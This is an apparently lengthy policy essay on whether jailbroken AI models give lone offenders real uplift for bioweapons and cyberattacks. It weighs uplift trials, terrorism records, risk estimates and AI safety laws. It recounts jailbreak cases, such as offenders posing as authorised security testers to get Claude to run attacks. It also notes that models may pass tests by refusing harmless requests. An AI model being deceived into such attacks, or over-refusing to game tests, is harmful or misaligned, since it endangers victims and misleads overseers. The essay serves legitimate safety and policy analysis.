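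An offender who uses a model only to save time can still do a lot of damage. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale once unimaginable, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about sixty runs. In Zero Energy, the models did original research and devised new techniques when they got stuck, which complicates Horne's claim that AI had not invented new ways to attack.

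The low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for vulnerability searches in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the risk from models that can now carry out whole attacks. However, the uplift from jailbreaking a closed model may not last long. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading closed ones, compared with the six to ten months it measured in 2025. Based on AISI's estimates, Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

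### The jailbreak tax

The Active Site and Zero Energy tests measured roughly the most help a jailbreak could provide, because the researchers had switched off safeguards. An offender who needs a jailbreak may get worse answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss the "jailbreak tax" and developed a way to measure it.

Checking whether a model's bomb instructions would work is difficult and dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then tried eight jailbreaks on the models and marked the answers to five sets of questions. All the jailbreaks got models to answer mathematics questions they had learned to refuse, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

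Small losses in accuracy add up when a task has many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unguarded model gets each step right 90% of the time and a jailbroken one 60%. The chance of getting all six steps of a task right then falls from 53% to less than 5%. The loss matters less for computer code, because an offender can test the code and ask again.

In 2025, Anthropic tested how much one jailbreak helped people plan how to acquire an infectious virus. The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and each had up to 16 hours. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert red-teamer.

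The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only the internet, despite getting an extra day because of technical problems. This trial is the closest match to the situation in the single-offender argument, and a successful jailbreak gave no measurable uplift in it. But with eight people in each group, the trial could not rule out a small benefit, and Anthropic warned that the result might not apply to other jailbreaks.

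Later evidence shows that not all jailbreaks make a model much less capable. The attacks Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2026 also made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, but OpenAI's automated search and AISI's experts both found jailbreaks that appeared to reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber ability only slightly or not at all.

The loss in performance therefore depends on the jailbreak, and an attacker with several to choose from will keep the one that degrades the model least. A skilled attacker can probably avoid most of the loss, but someone who copies the first prompt that works may suffer all of it without realising.

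### Novices, experts and small groups

In biology, a model gives a lone novice a better plan and helps them get further with some laboratory tasks, but the trials have not shown that it enables many novices to finish the work. A jailbroken model may help even less than the unguarded ones in those trials. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is that the evidence is old, and the models of late 2026 may have overcome the errors with DNA that held novices back in 2025. A ban on biological help for novices would therefore guard mostly against what current and future models might do.

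A jailbreak already helps a novice a lot with cyberattacks if it lasts through a long task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took over 15 hours, and in normal use, monitoring could interrupt the model at any point. The novice would also need a way into the target network and a way to avoid its defenders. Mathur quotes AISI naming both, along with the developer's safeguards, as barriers that remain for a real attacker.

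A lone expert already has more ability than a novice, so has less to gain from basic instruction. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned unguarded versions of Opus 4 for two days and concluded that the model was unlikely to help experts enough to be a substantial concern, though it gave some help on at least one point. This is one person's opinion of an old model. Experts are also better than novices at asking precise questions and spotting wrong answers. The best model in the original study of the virology test scored 44%, about twice the virologists' average. A current model could plausibly save an expert months of failed experiments, but none of these trials measured that.

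People between novices and experts may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, for the same reasons that experts can use a model well. There are far more biology graduates than specialists in making viruses. If a model could bring even a small share of those graduates close to specialist level, it would increase the number of capable people much more than helping a few existing experts work faster would.

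A small group can divide the work and recruit someone with the skill it lacks, so it depends less on a model for knowledge. Most of the teams in RAND's exercise were meant to include a strategist, a biologist and someone familiar with language models, and they got no measurable benefit from 2023 models. In a cyberattack, a group with one skilled member could gain more than a novice or an expert working alone. That member could find a way into a network and watch for defenders while the others ran copies of the model against further targets. AISI's result came from models with no human help, so it may understate what such a group could do.

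## How many people would try, and what else stops them

Between 1990 and 2024, terrorists and other armed groups carried out or attempted 284 attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, killing at least 546 people. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, took these figures from a University of Maryland database of public reports. Only 28 of the attacks involved a biological agent, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that can't spread between people.

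No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, and the reason matters for the single-offender argument. A model that makes more people capable of causing one adds little risk if hardly anyone wants to, but it removes the main protection if many people want to and can't.

### Offenders who lacked the skill or the will

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass death with biological weapons and failed. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level. From 1990 to 1993, members sprayed tons of liquid around Tokyo, hoping it contained botulinum toxin or anthrax bacteria. Nobody seems to have fallen ill,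 including the members who breathed it in, most likely because the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands (Kallenborn and Ackerman, *Existential Terrorism*, 2023). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult that drew on interviews with insiders, said that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

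In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) took the cult's failure as evidence that biological weapons are much harder to make than many people had claimed. Bleek was less reassured, because the cult's mistakes contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task, and a later group might make fewer. A good AI model could plausibly have corrected some of those mistakes, but it could not have given members laboratory practice.

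The anthrax letters sent to news organisations and the US Congress in 2001 led to 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent them alone. The Council's review later questioned this conclusion, according to Pruitt at History.com. If the department was right, Ivins had the training and the bacteria that Aum lacked, but he mailed the bacteria in a few envelopes instead of trying to kill as many people as possible.

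People with no special education have also killed with such materials. Binder's records include 12 individuals who each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. Their motives were criminal rather than ideological, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. They killed an average of about 17 people each, far from the scale of a pandemic.

Kallenborn and Ackerman, like Bostrom, expect at least a few people to want to destroy civilisation. They take some comfort from the fact that this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and that few ideologies could persuade several people to join in. A capable model might weaken that protection by doing work that an offender would otherwise need accomplices for.

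### Few willing people or few able ones

Counting past plots can't settle how many people would try, because people choose plots they think they can carry out. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found that lone actors and small cells largely matched their ambitions to their abilities. The records would therefore count someone as a gunman even if he would have released a plague had he thought it possible.

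Abandoned plots are more informative, since those offenders had at least considered the weapon. Binder counts 32 abandoned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots, 12 of which led to a conventional plot. In one case from 2016, a couple in Britain planned to use the poison ricin, then switched to a bomb. Those who switched were willing to kill, but something about the first weapon put them off. Blocking their access to it probably saves lives if the substitute is less deadly, but they remain dangerous.

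*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate willingness from ability. Righetti estimated the yearly chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He then repeated the estimate for a future in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, with no new safeguards. These are his main assumptions for two of his three groups.

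| | Biologists with a PhD and laboratory skills | Science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory, now | 20% | 1% |
| Could do so with AI coaching | 40% | 11% |
| Would try in a given year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million |
| Would try with AI coaching | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million |

In Righetti's model, biologists at present account for about three-quarters of the risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one. AI coaching raises the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic about sevenfold, from 0.15% to roughly 1%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his work gave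 similar median figures, 0.1% and 0.6%.

Amodei expected scientists to be less dangerous than the people AI would newly enable, because scientists have more to lose. Righetti assumes the opposite, because he thinks biologists are more likely to have the idea and to believe it would work. If AI-coached graduates were as willing as he thinks biologists are, the yearly chance in his model would be nearly 4% rather than 1%.

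The record can't show which of them is right. By Righetti's figures, about 20,000 biologists could make a virus and get past the practical obstacles. If that had been true for 30 years, there would have been 600,000 person-years with no known case of one of them releasing a virus they had made. By the rule of three, this is compatible with any rate up to five attacks per million person-years, more than 16 times his estimate.

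The true rate could also be much lower. *How big are risks from non-state actors*, an analysis of terrorism from 2010 to 2019, found about one attack of any kind a year for every three million people in Western countries, and most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Righetti's estimate therefore implies that biologists try to make an epidemic virus about as often, per person, as Westerners in general commit any terrorist attack. That looks high, even though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because he counts anyone who puts in a month's work, including those who then give up.

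Counting secret or unreported plots would raise the estimate. Public records contain about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use ricin. If plots involving viruses go unrecorded as often, a rate based on public cases would be about 30 times too low.

People's impatience may prevent more attacks than their lack of hatred does. Righetti estimates that of the people who spend a month on such a project, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Today, most of the graduates who might succeed are among the few who would persist for at least six months. A model would therefore increase the danger most if it shortened the work to the few months that an ordinary offender would put in.

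AI companies can see what people ask for before they have any ability to carry out an attack, which is evidence terrorism researchers have never had. A single request for a pathogen is a poor sign of intent because novelists and red-teamers make them too, but it means much more when a user keeps returning for weeks after repeated refusals and asks where to obtain materials. If companies gave vetted researchers counts of such users, the researchers would no longer have to estimate how many people have the motive from a few dozen historical cases.

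### What offenders have done with AI

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against illegal activity, as The Star reported in *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025). Neither account mentions a jailbreak, and a trained soldier could probably have found the same information with a search engine. The authorities said he had killed himself and did not intend to kill others, according to Information Age's *ChatGPT used to plan Vegas Cybertruck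 blast*.

In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program and that another man had supplied chemicals, but they did not allege a jailbreak. The bomber objected to people being brought into the world, a motive closer than Livelsberger's to the one assumed in the single-offender argument. Righetti lists this outlook, anti-natalism, among the ideologies that might lead somebody to start an epidemic.

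The criminal in the clearest jailbreak case wanted money. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, in about a month. The offender's standing instructions to Claude claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to steal, worked out how much each victim could pay and wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one person had achieved the impact of a criminal team. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of attack.

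In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group deceived Claude in a similar way, by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work against about 30 targets, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A state can hire hackers, so the model mainly saved labour.

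Some misuse needs no jailbreak because the requests themselves are harmless. Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs whose wages were meant to fund weapons programmes. Many seemed unable to do basic technical work without it. Most of their requests were for ordinary website code, which no safeguard should refuse, so the only useful checks were on users' identities and on hiring.

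In July 2026, Timm and colleagues wrote that lone actors had used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups had used models in combat and daily operations. They did not say whether any of these users had jailbroken a model. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 code names for malicious actors under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, so the cases from 2025 were not isolated.

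None of these accounts links a mass-casualty attack to a jailbreak. The documented jailbreaks were by an extortionist who wanted money and a state that wanted secrets, while the lone bombers apparently used answers they got without a jailbreak. The cases are good evidence that malicious people get past safeguards in practice and that one of them can harm many organisations, but weak evidence about people who want to kill thousands, because such people are rarer and have less chance to practise.

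### Materials, DNA orders and the police

An offender with complete instructions still has to obtain materials and equipment. Suppliers of bomb-making materials may refuse or report a suspicious order. There are fewer such checks on biological weapons, because ordinary laboratory equipment is cheap, mostly uncontrolled and often available second-hand. The best time to intervene is probably when the offender orders DNA. Companies that make DNA can use synthesis screening, which means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

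When Righetti wrote in 2025, governments had issued guidelines on screening DNA orders but didn't legally require it, and practice varied a lot between companies. Researchers had also reported ways to disguise an order, though others disputed their methods. Even so, the median expert in one survey thought only 10% of science graduates could get the DNA for the 1918 influenza virus without mandatory screening.

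Fear of being traced can deter offenders even when nobody is watching them. Aum chose not to buy bacteria from legitimate collections in case the police traced the purchase back to the cult, and this may be why it ended up with useless material.

The police have a mixed record. In one study that Righetti cites, 26% of lone terrorists told somebody their specific plans, and another found that 76% leaked something. But in a third study, lone offenders were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 for groups. After neighbours complained about a foul smell from Aum's building in Tokyo in 1993, police took samples but didn't have them tested until after the subway attack. In California, officials discovered an illegal biology laboratory only because it had broken building rules.

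Chatbots could change how offenders leak their plans. A person who consults a model instead of an acquaintance avoids someone who might have called the police, but leaves a record with a company. That record can help prevent a crime only if the company reads it and knows when to report it. Someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no such record.

Righetti estimates the chance of getting past these practical obstacles at 65% for a biologist who can do the laboratory work and 26% for a graduate who can. Halving both figures, and the corresponding figure for his third group, would halve the risk of an epidemic whichever model the offender had used, which safeguards on a single company's model can't do.

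### The case for downstream defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it came from a salesperson or a thief, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. The argument is strong for requests with many innocent uses, but weaker for detailed help with a pathogen, because few honest users need that help and many people may die if the defence comes late.

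Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide these defences into those that avoid the harmful use, those that defend against it once it has begun and those that remedy the damage. For an engineered virus, examples would be DNA screening, protective masks and hospital treatment, respectively. Bernardi and colleagues also expect restrictions on models to become harder to maintain as the cost of building a given capability falls and more developers can afford it.

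Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a related argument in 2025. She used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a leading model first gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. She argued that governments can't prevent the spread forever, so they should use this time to prepare. On this view, safeguards on leading models are worth having even though they only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, as long as somebody uses the delay to prepare.

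The buffer may be too short for the slower defences. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind, so defenders would have about that long if developers release those models without effective protection. A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but replacing the control systems in a country's water plants or building a vaccine factory takes years. Governments would have to start such projects before a model has the dangerous ability, based on a forecast.

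### Why software and biology differ

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Software flaws illustrate why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found that the defender hasn't repaired.

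| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every repair | Usable flaws if they install 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

As AI gets better at finding flaws, the attacker gains at first but later loses ground, because both sides eventually find nearly every flaw and the defender repairs them. But if a fifth of the repairs are never installed, the attacker ends up with more than twice as many usable flaws as at the start. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, similarly notes that in theory a perfectly secured system leaves nothing to attack, but in practice many organisations struggle with basic security.

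Defending people against a new pathogen is slower than updating software, because researchers have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it while the pathogen spreads. CeSIA's chapter repeats an estimate that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000 and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion. The ratio exaggerates the attacker's advantage, since one vaccine can protect millions of people, and masks and cleaner indoor air work against many pathogens at once. Masks and cleaner air would also save lives in natural epidemics, so a government can justify paying for them without first settling the motive premise.

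Righetti nevertheless assumes that if an attacker released a virus able to cause an epidemic, measures such as quarantine would prevent the epidemic only a fifth of the time. Governments have contained Ebola outbreaks but not COVID-19.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds that attackers usually need less coordination than defenders do, and that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. The case for relying on downstream defences is therefore strongest for software that its makers can repair quickly and weakest for contagious pathogens. With pathogens, a few months of delay from a model's safeguards could be the most valuable but would be too short to prepare the public.

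## Security requirements for developers

If a stranger uses an AI model to harm people who aren't the developer's customers, the developer bears only a small part of the harm. Economists call the rest an externality, and governments often regulate products that create externalities, as they do with factory smoke. In a hypothetical case, better safeguards would cost a developer $50 million a year and prevent $500 million of expected harm, of which only $10 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and lost sales. The developer would save a net $40 million by leaving the safeguards out, and everyone else would lose $490 million.

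Customers are unlikely to demand those safeguards. A business that buys an AI assistant wants protection against prompt injection because it would be the victim, but a jailbreak by another customer does not harm it. This may be one reason Google's models did well in prompt injection tests and badly in jailbreak tests, although the two tests used different versions of Gemini.

Even a careful developer can't protect the public alone, because offenders can switch to a competitor's model that is easier to jailbreak. People who accept the single-offender argument therefore want rules that bind every developer of a sufficiently capable model. Some of these rules depend on more of the argument being true than others do.

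| Rule | Premises it depends on most | When it would achieve little |
|---|---|---|
| A required level of robustness | All five | Offenders can use a model that the rule doesn't cover |
| Outside testing before release | Bypass, uplift | Testers are less skilled than offenders, or nobody acts on the results |
| A published safety plan | Remedy | The plan is vague |
| An audit of that plan | Remedy | The company follows a weak plan faithfully |
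| Reports of serious incidents | Barriers, remedy | The first incident is already a catastrophe |
| A protected way to report jailbreaks | Bypass | Offenders find jailbreaks first and keep them secret |

The last four rules barely affect honest users, so a government could adopt them without being sure that models provide uplift. A required level of robustness is harder to justify, because stronger safeguards also block harmless requests, such as a virologist's question, and blocking those is only worthwhile if the danger is real.

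### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring robustness. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

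The code contains much of the single-offender argument. One feature it associates with systemic risk is "asymmetric impact", meaning that a few people can cause disproportionate harm. It also lists factors for companies to consider, including the number and motivation of malicious actors, how easily somebody could remove a model's guardrails, and whether the model makes weapons much easier to produce. These three factors correspond to the motive, bypass and uplift premises.

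Companies that sign the code must have safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for which the code gives jailbreaking as an example. They may release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw it until they fix the problem.

This requirement concerns results, but each company largely sets its own standard for meeting it. The company defines the levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and explains why. The code sets no minimum number of expert hours, maximum attack success rate or minimum cost of a jailbreak. But the company must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, so officials can see how it decided that its safeguards were good enough.

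The code's testing rules are more specific. Companies must try to break their own safeguards with state-of-the-art methods and normally have qualified outsiders test the model too. They can skip the outside tests if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

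### California, New York and Illinois

None of the three American states with laws on advanced AI sets a required level of robustness. The first of these laws, *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company reduces catastrophic risks and uses third parties to check that its measures work. When it releases a model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far third parties were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any.

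New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly the same content. It requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". It also creates an office that can write further rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could plausibly require reports of serious jailbreaks without passing another law.

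Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), adds an annual independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require one. The auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

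The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework section, which mostly means following its own plan. A developer could pass the audit even if AISI's experts could break its model in six hours, as long as it had tested and reviewed the model as promised.

| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of robustness | "Sufficiently robust", with no figure | None | None | None |
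| Safety plan | Sent to the regulator, with a public summary where needed | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published, from 2028 |
| Outside check | Independent testing, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The state laws' requirements therefore depend on what companies have chosen to write in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like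 pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company violating its framework.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not how well their safeguards work. Still, they show a problem with fining companies for breaking their own frameworks, as all three states do. A company that promises to withstand 100 hours of expert attack could be fined for failing, while a violation would be hard to prove against one that promises "appropriate" safeguards. The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could face that fine. Repeat violations cost up to $3 million each in New York and Illinois.

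The states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of the misuse that jailbreaks have led to so far. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". An offender who directs a jailbroken model through an attack on a hospital may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage the attack does. The extortionist who used Claude Code demanded sums far below $1 billion. Under the EU code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a single death within ten. Neither the code nor the state laws require an incident report for a dangerous jailbreak that hasn't harmed anyone.

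The state laws are stricter about uplift than developers' severity scales. The laws exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form, but not if the source is another AI model of the same general kind, so a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too.

### The federal order of June 2026

Federal policy relies on cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order's opening rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The order directs federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced models and asks the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity (Reuters, 2026, *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security*).

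The government gets up to 30 days of early access to a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Earlier reports had described this period as a government review. The May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers.

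The order gives officials no power to refuse a release. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, it expressly disclaims any authority to create licences, preclearance or permits. If government testers found a universal jailbreak on the 29th day, they could ask the developer to fix it, but they would need another law to require a fix. The government used another power ten days after the order, when it restricted Fable 5 through export controls.

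Thirty days is long enough to test whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed, since AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol. It is too short for a laboratory trial of uplift like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

At the end of June, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they could attack both before a broad release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. These commitments are useful, but a voluntary scheme covers only the developers who agree to it, and offenders have the most to gain from models whose developers don't.

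### A common standard and outside testers

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard makes "sufficiently robust" more precise by listing the attacks that a model must withstand. Anthropic has proposed that government and industry jointly develop a shared security and evaluation standard. It would be voluntary at first, but the company wants strong regulation eventually to apply the same rules to every leading developer. The two approaches differ mainly in who decides what counts as passing. Companies that help write a standard know which attacks are realistic, but they could also leave out attacks that their own models would fail to withstand.

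In January 2026 Amodei wanted to begin with transparency rules, but in November he outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

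The single-offender argument supports outside testing and resident evaluators, because outsiders can't easily check a company's own account of its safeguards. The waiting period addresses a different fear, that AI development will become too fast for people to control, so someone could accept every premise about malicious users and still reject the waiting period.

### Reporting jailbreaks after release

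Even good testing will miss some jailbreaks that outsiders later find. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that these people often have no safe way to tell the developer. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete reporting routes. For jailbreaks involving weapons, both required a non-disclosure agreement that could stop a researcher from ever discussing the finding, even after a fix. It was also unclear whether the researcher could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

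Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

A company may have a legal reason to stay silent, because a record that it knew about a danger could later help a victim prove negligence. A law could reverse this incentive by requiring developers to acknowledge reports and treating an ignored warning as a violation in itself.

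Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to immediately narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish the criteria they use to grade jailbreaks, accept reports all year round, and share what they learn with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, and warn every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. The developers would then have a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

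The comparison with software is imperfect because a repair to a program usually removes the flaw, whereas a patch for a jailbreak may not, so even an old report could help an attacker. The proposal allows for this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret and letting researchers describe their work only in general terms. Gleave's organisation tests models for a living and might benefit from stronger rules, but anyone can easily confirm that reporting routes are lacking.

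Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. If those reports are accurate, a terrorist group might be able to find the same jailbreak that a researcher described in an unanswered email.

European rules already protect some of these researchers. Companies that sign the code may not retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But this protection seems to cover only evaluators the company has given access, so someone who discovers a jailbreak from an ordinary account may not qualify.

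### What a rule can demand of imperfect safeguards

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a law required complete resistance, no developer of a useful model could comply, and officials could punish any company they chose. A workable rule has to specify what kind of attacker the safeguards must stop.

The EU code defines several attackers for the theft of model weights, including a group roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It has no such definition for jailbreaks. A regulator could write one, such as a single person who has no specialist training but has a month of spare time and $1,000 for fees. Judging by FAR.AI's results, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail against this attacker in most areas, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might pass. If the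 rule named a team like AISI's, all four would probably fail.

Companies will train their models to pass whatever test a regulator chooses. If the test consists of well-known attacks, this is partly intended, because a model that resists them is safer against an offender who copies prompts from a forum. But a company that learns the exact test questions could block only those. To prevent this, regulators could keep part of the test secret, change it often and hire people who adapt their attacks. The EU code also forbids companies from training on outside evaluators' tests without permission.

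Developers could also cheat on a jailbreak test in two less obvious ways. A model that refuses nearly everything will pass any such test, so the test also has to count the harmless requests the model refuses. A company might also submit a better-protected version than the one it sells.

### Costs and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by shutting out competitors. Rules can do this when compliance costs every developer about the same amount, because smaller companies then spend a larger share of their revenue on it. A hypothetical cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion.

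To avoid this, the state laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of equally large models have to publish basic information and report incidents, but they don't need a framework or an audit. The EU code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways.

These exemptions weaken the rules where, by the single-offender argument, they matter most. A developer's revenue makes no difference to an offender, and a small company with a capable model and poor safeguards could become the easiest source of help. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. A better compromise would require the basic test of known attacks for any model with dangerous abilities, regardless of the developer's size, and require the expensive paperwork only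 from large companies. FAR.AI's method is mostly automated, so a public body could run the test and spare small developers the cost.

Industry has also used its influence to weaken rules. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, New York's original bill provided for fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. In Illinois, much of the technology lobby fought the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

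Sacks's charge fits the mandatory assessments in Amodei's plan better than it fits the proposed waiting period. Assessments would burden a newcomer more than Anthropic. The waiting period would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to keep competitors out.

### Foreign and open-weight models

A rule that binds only American and European companies might lead offenders to use a Chinese model. The state laws formally apply more widely, to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A foreign company with customers or offices in the United States has much more to lose by not complying than one that only publishes weights.

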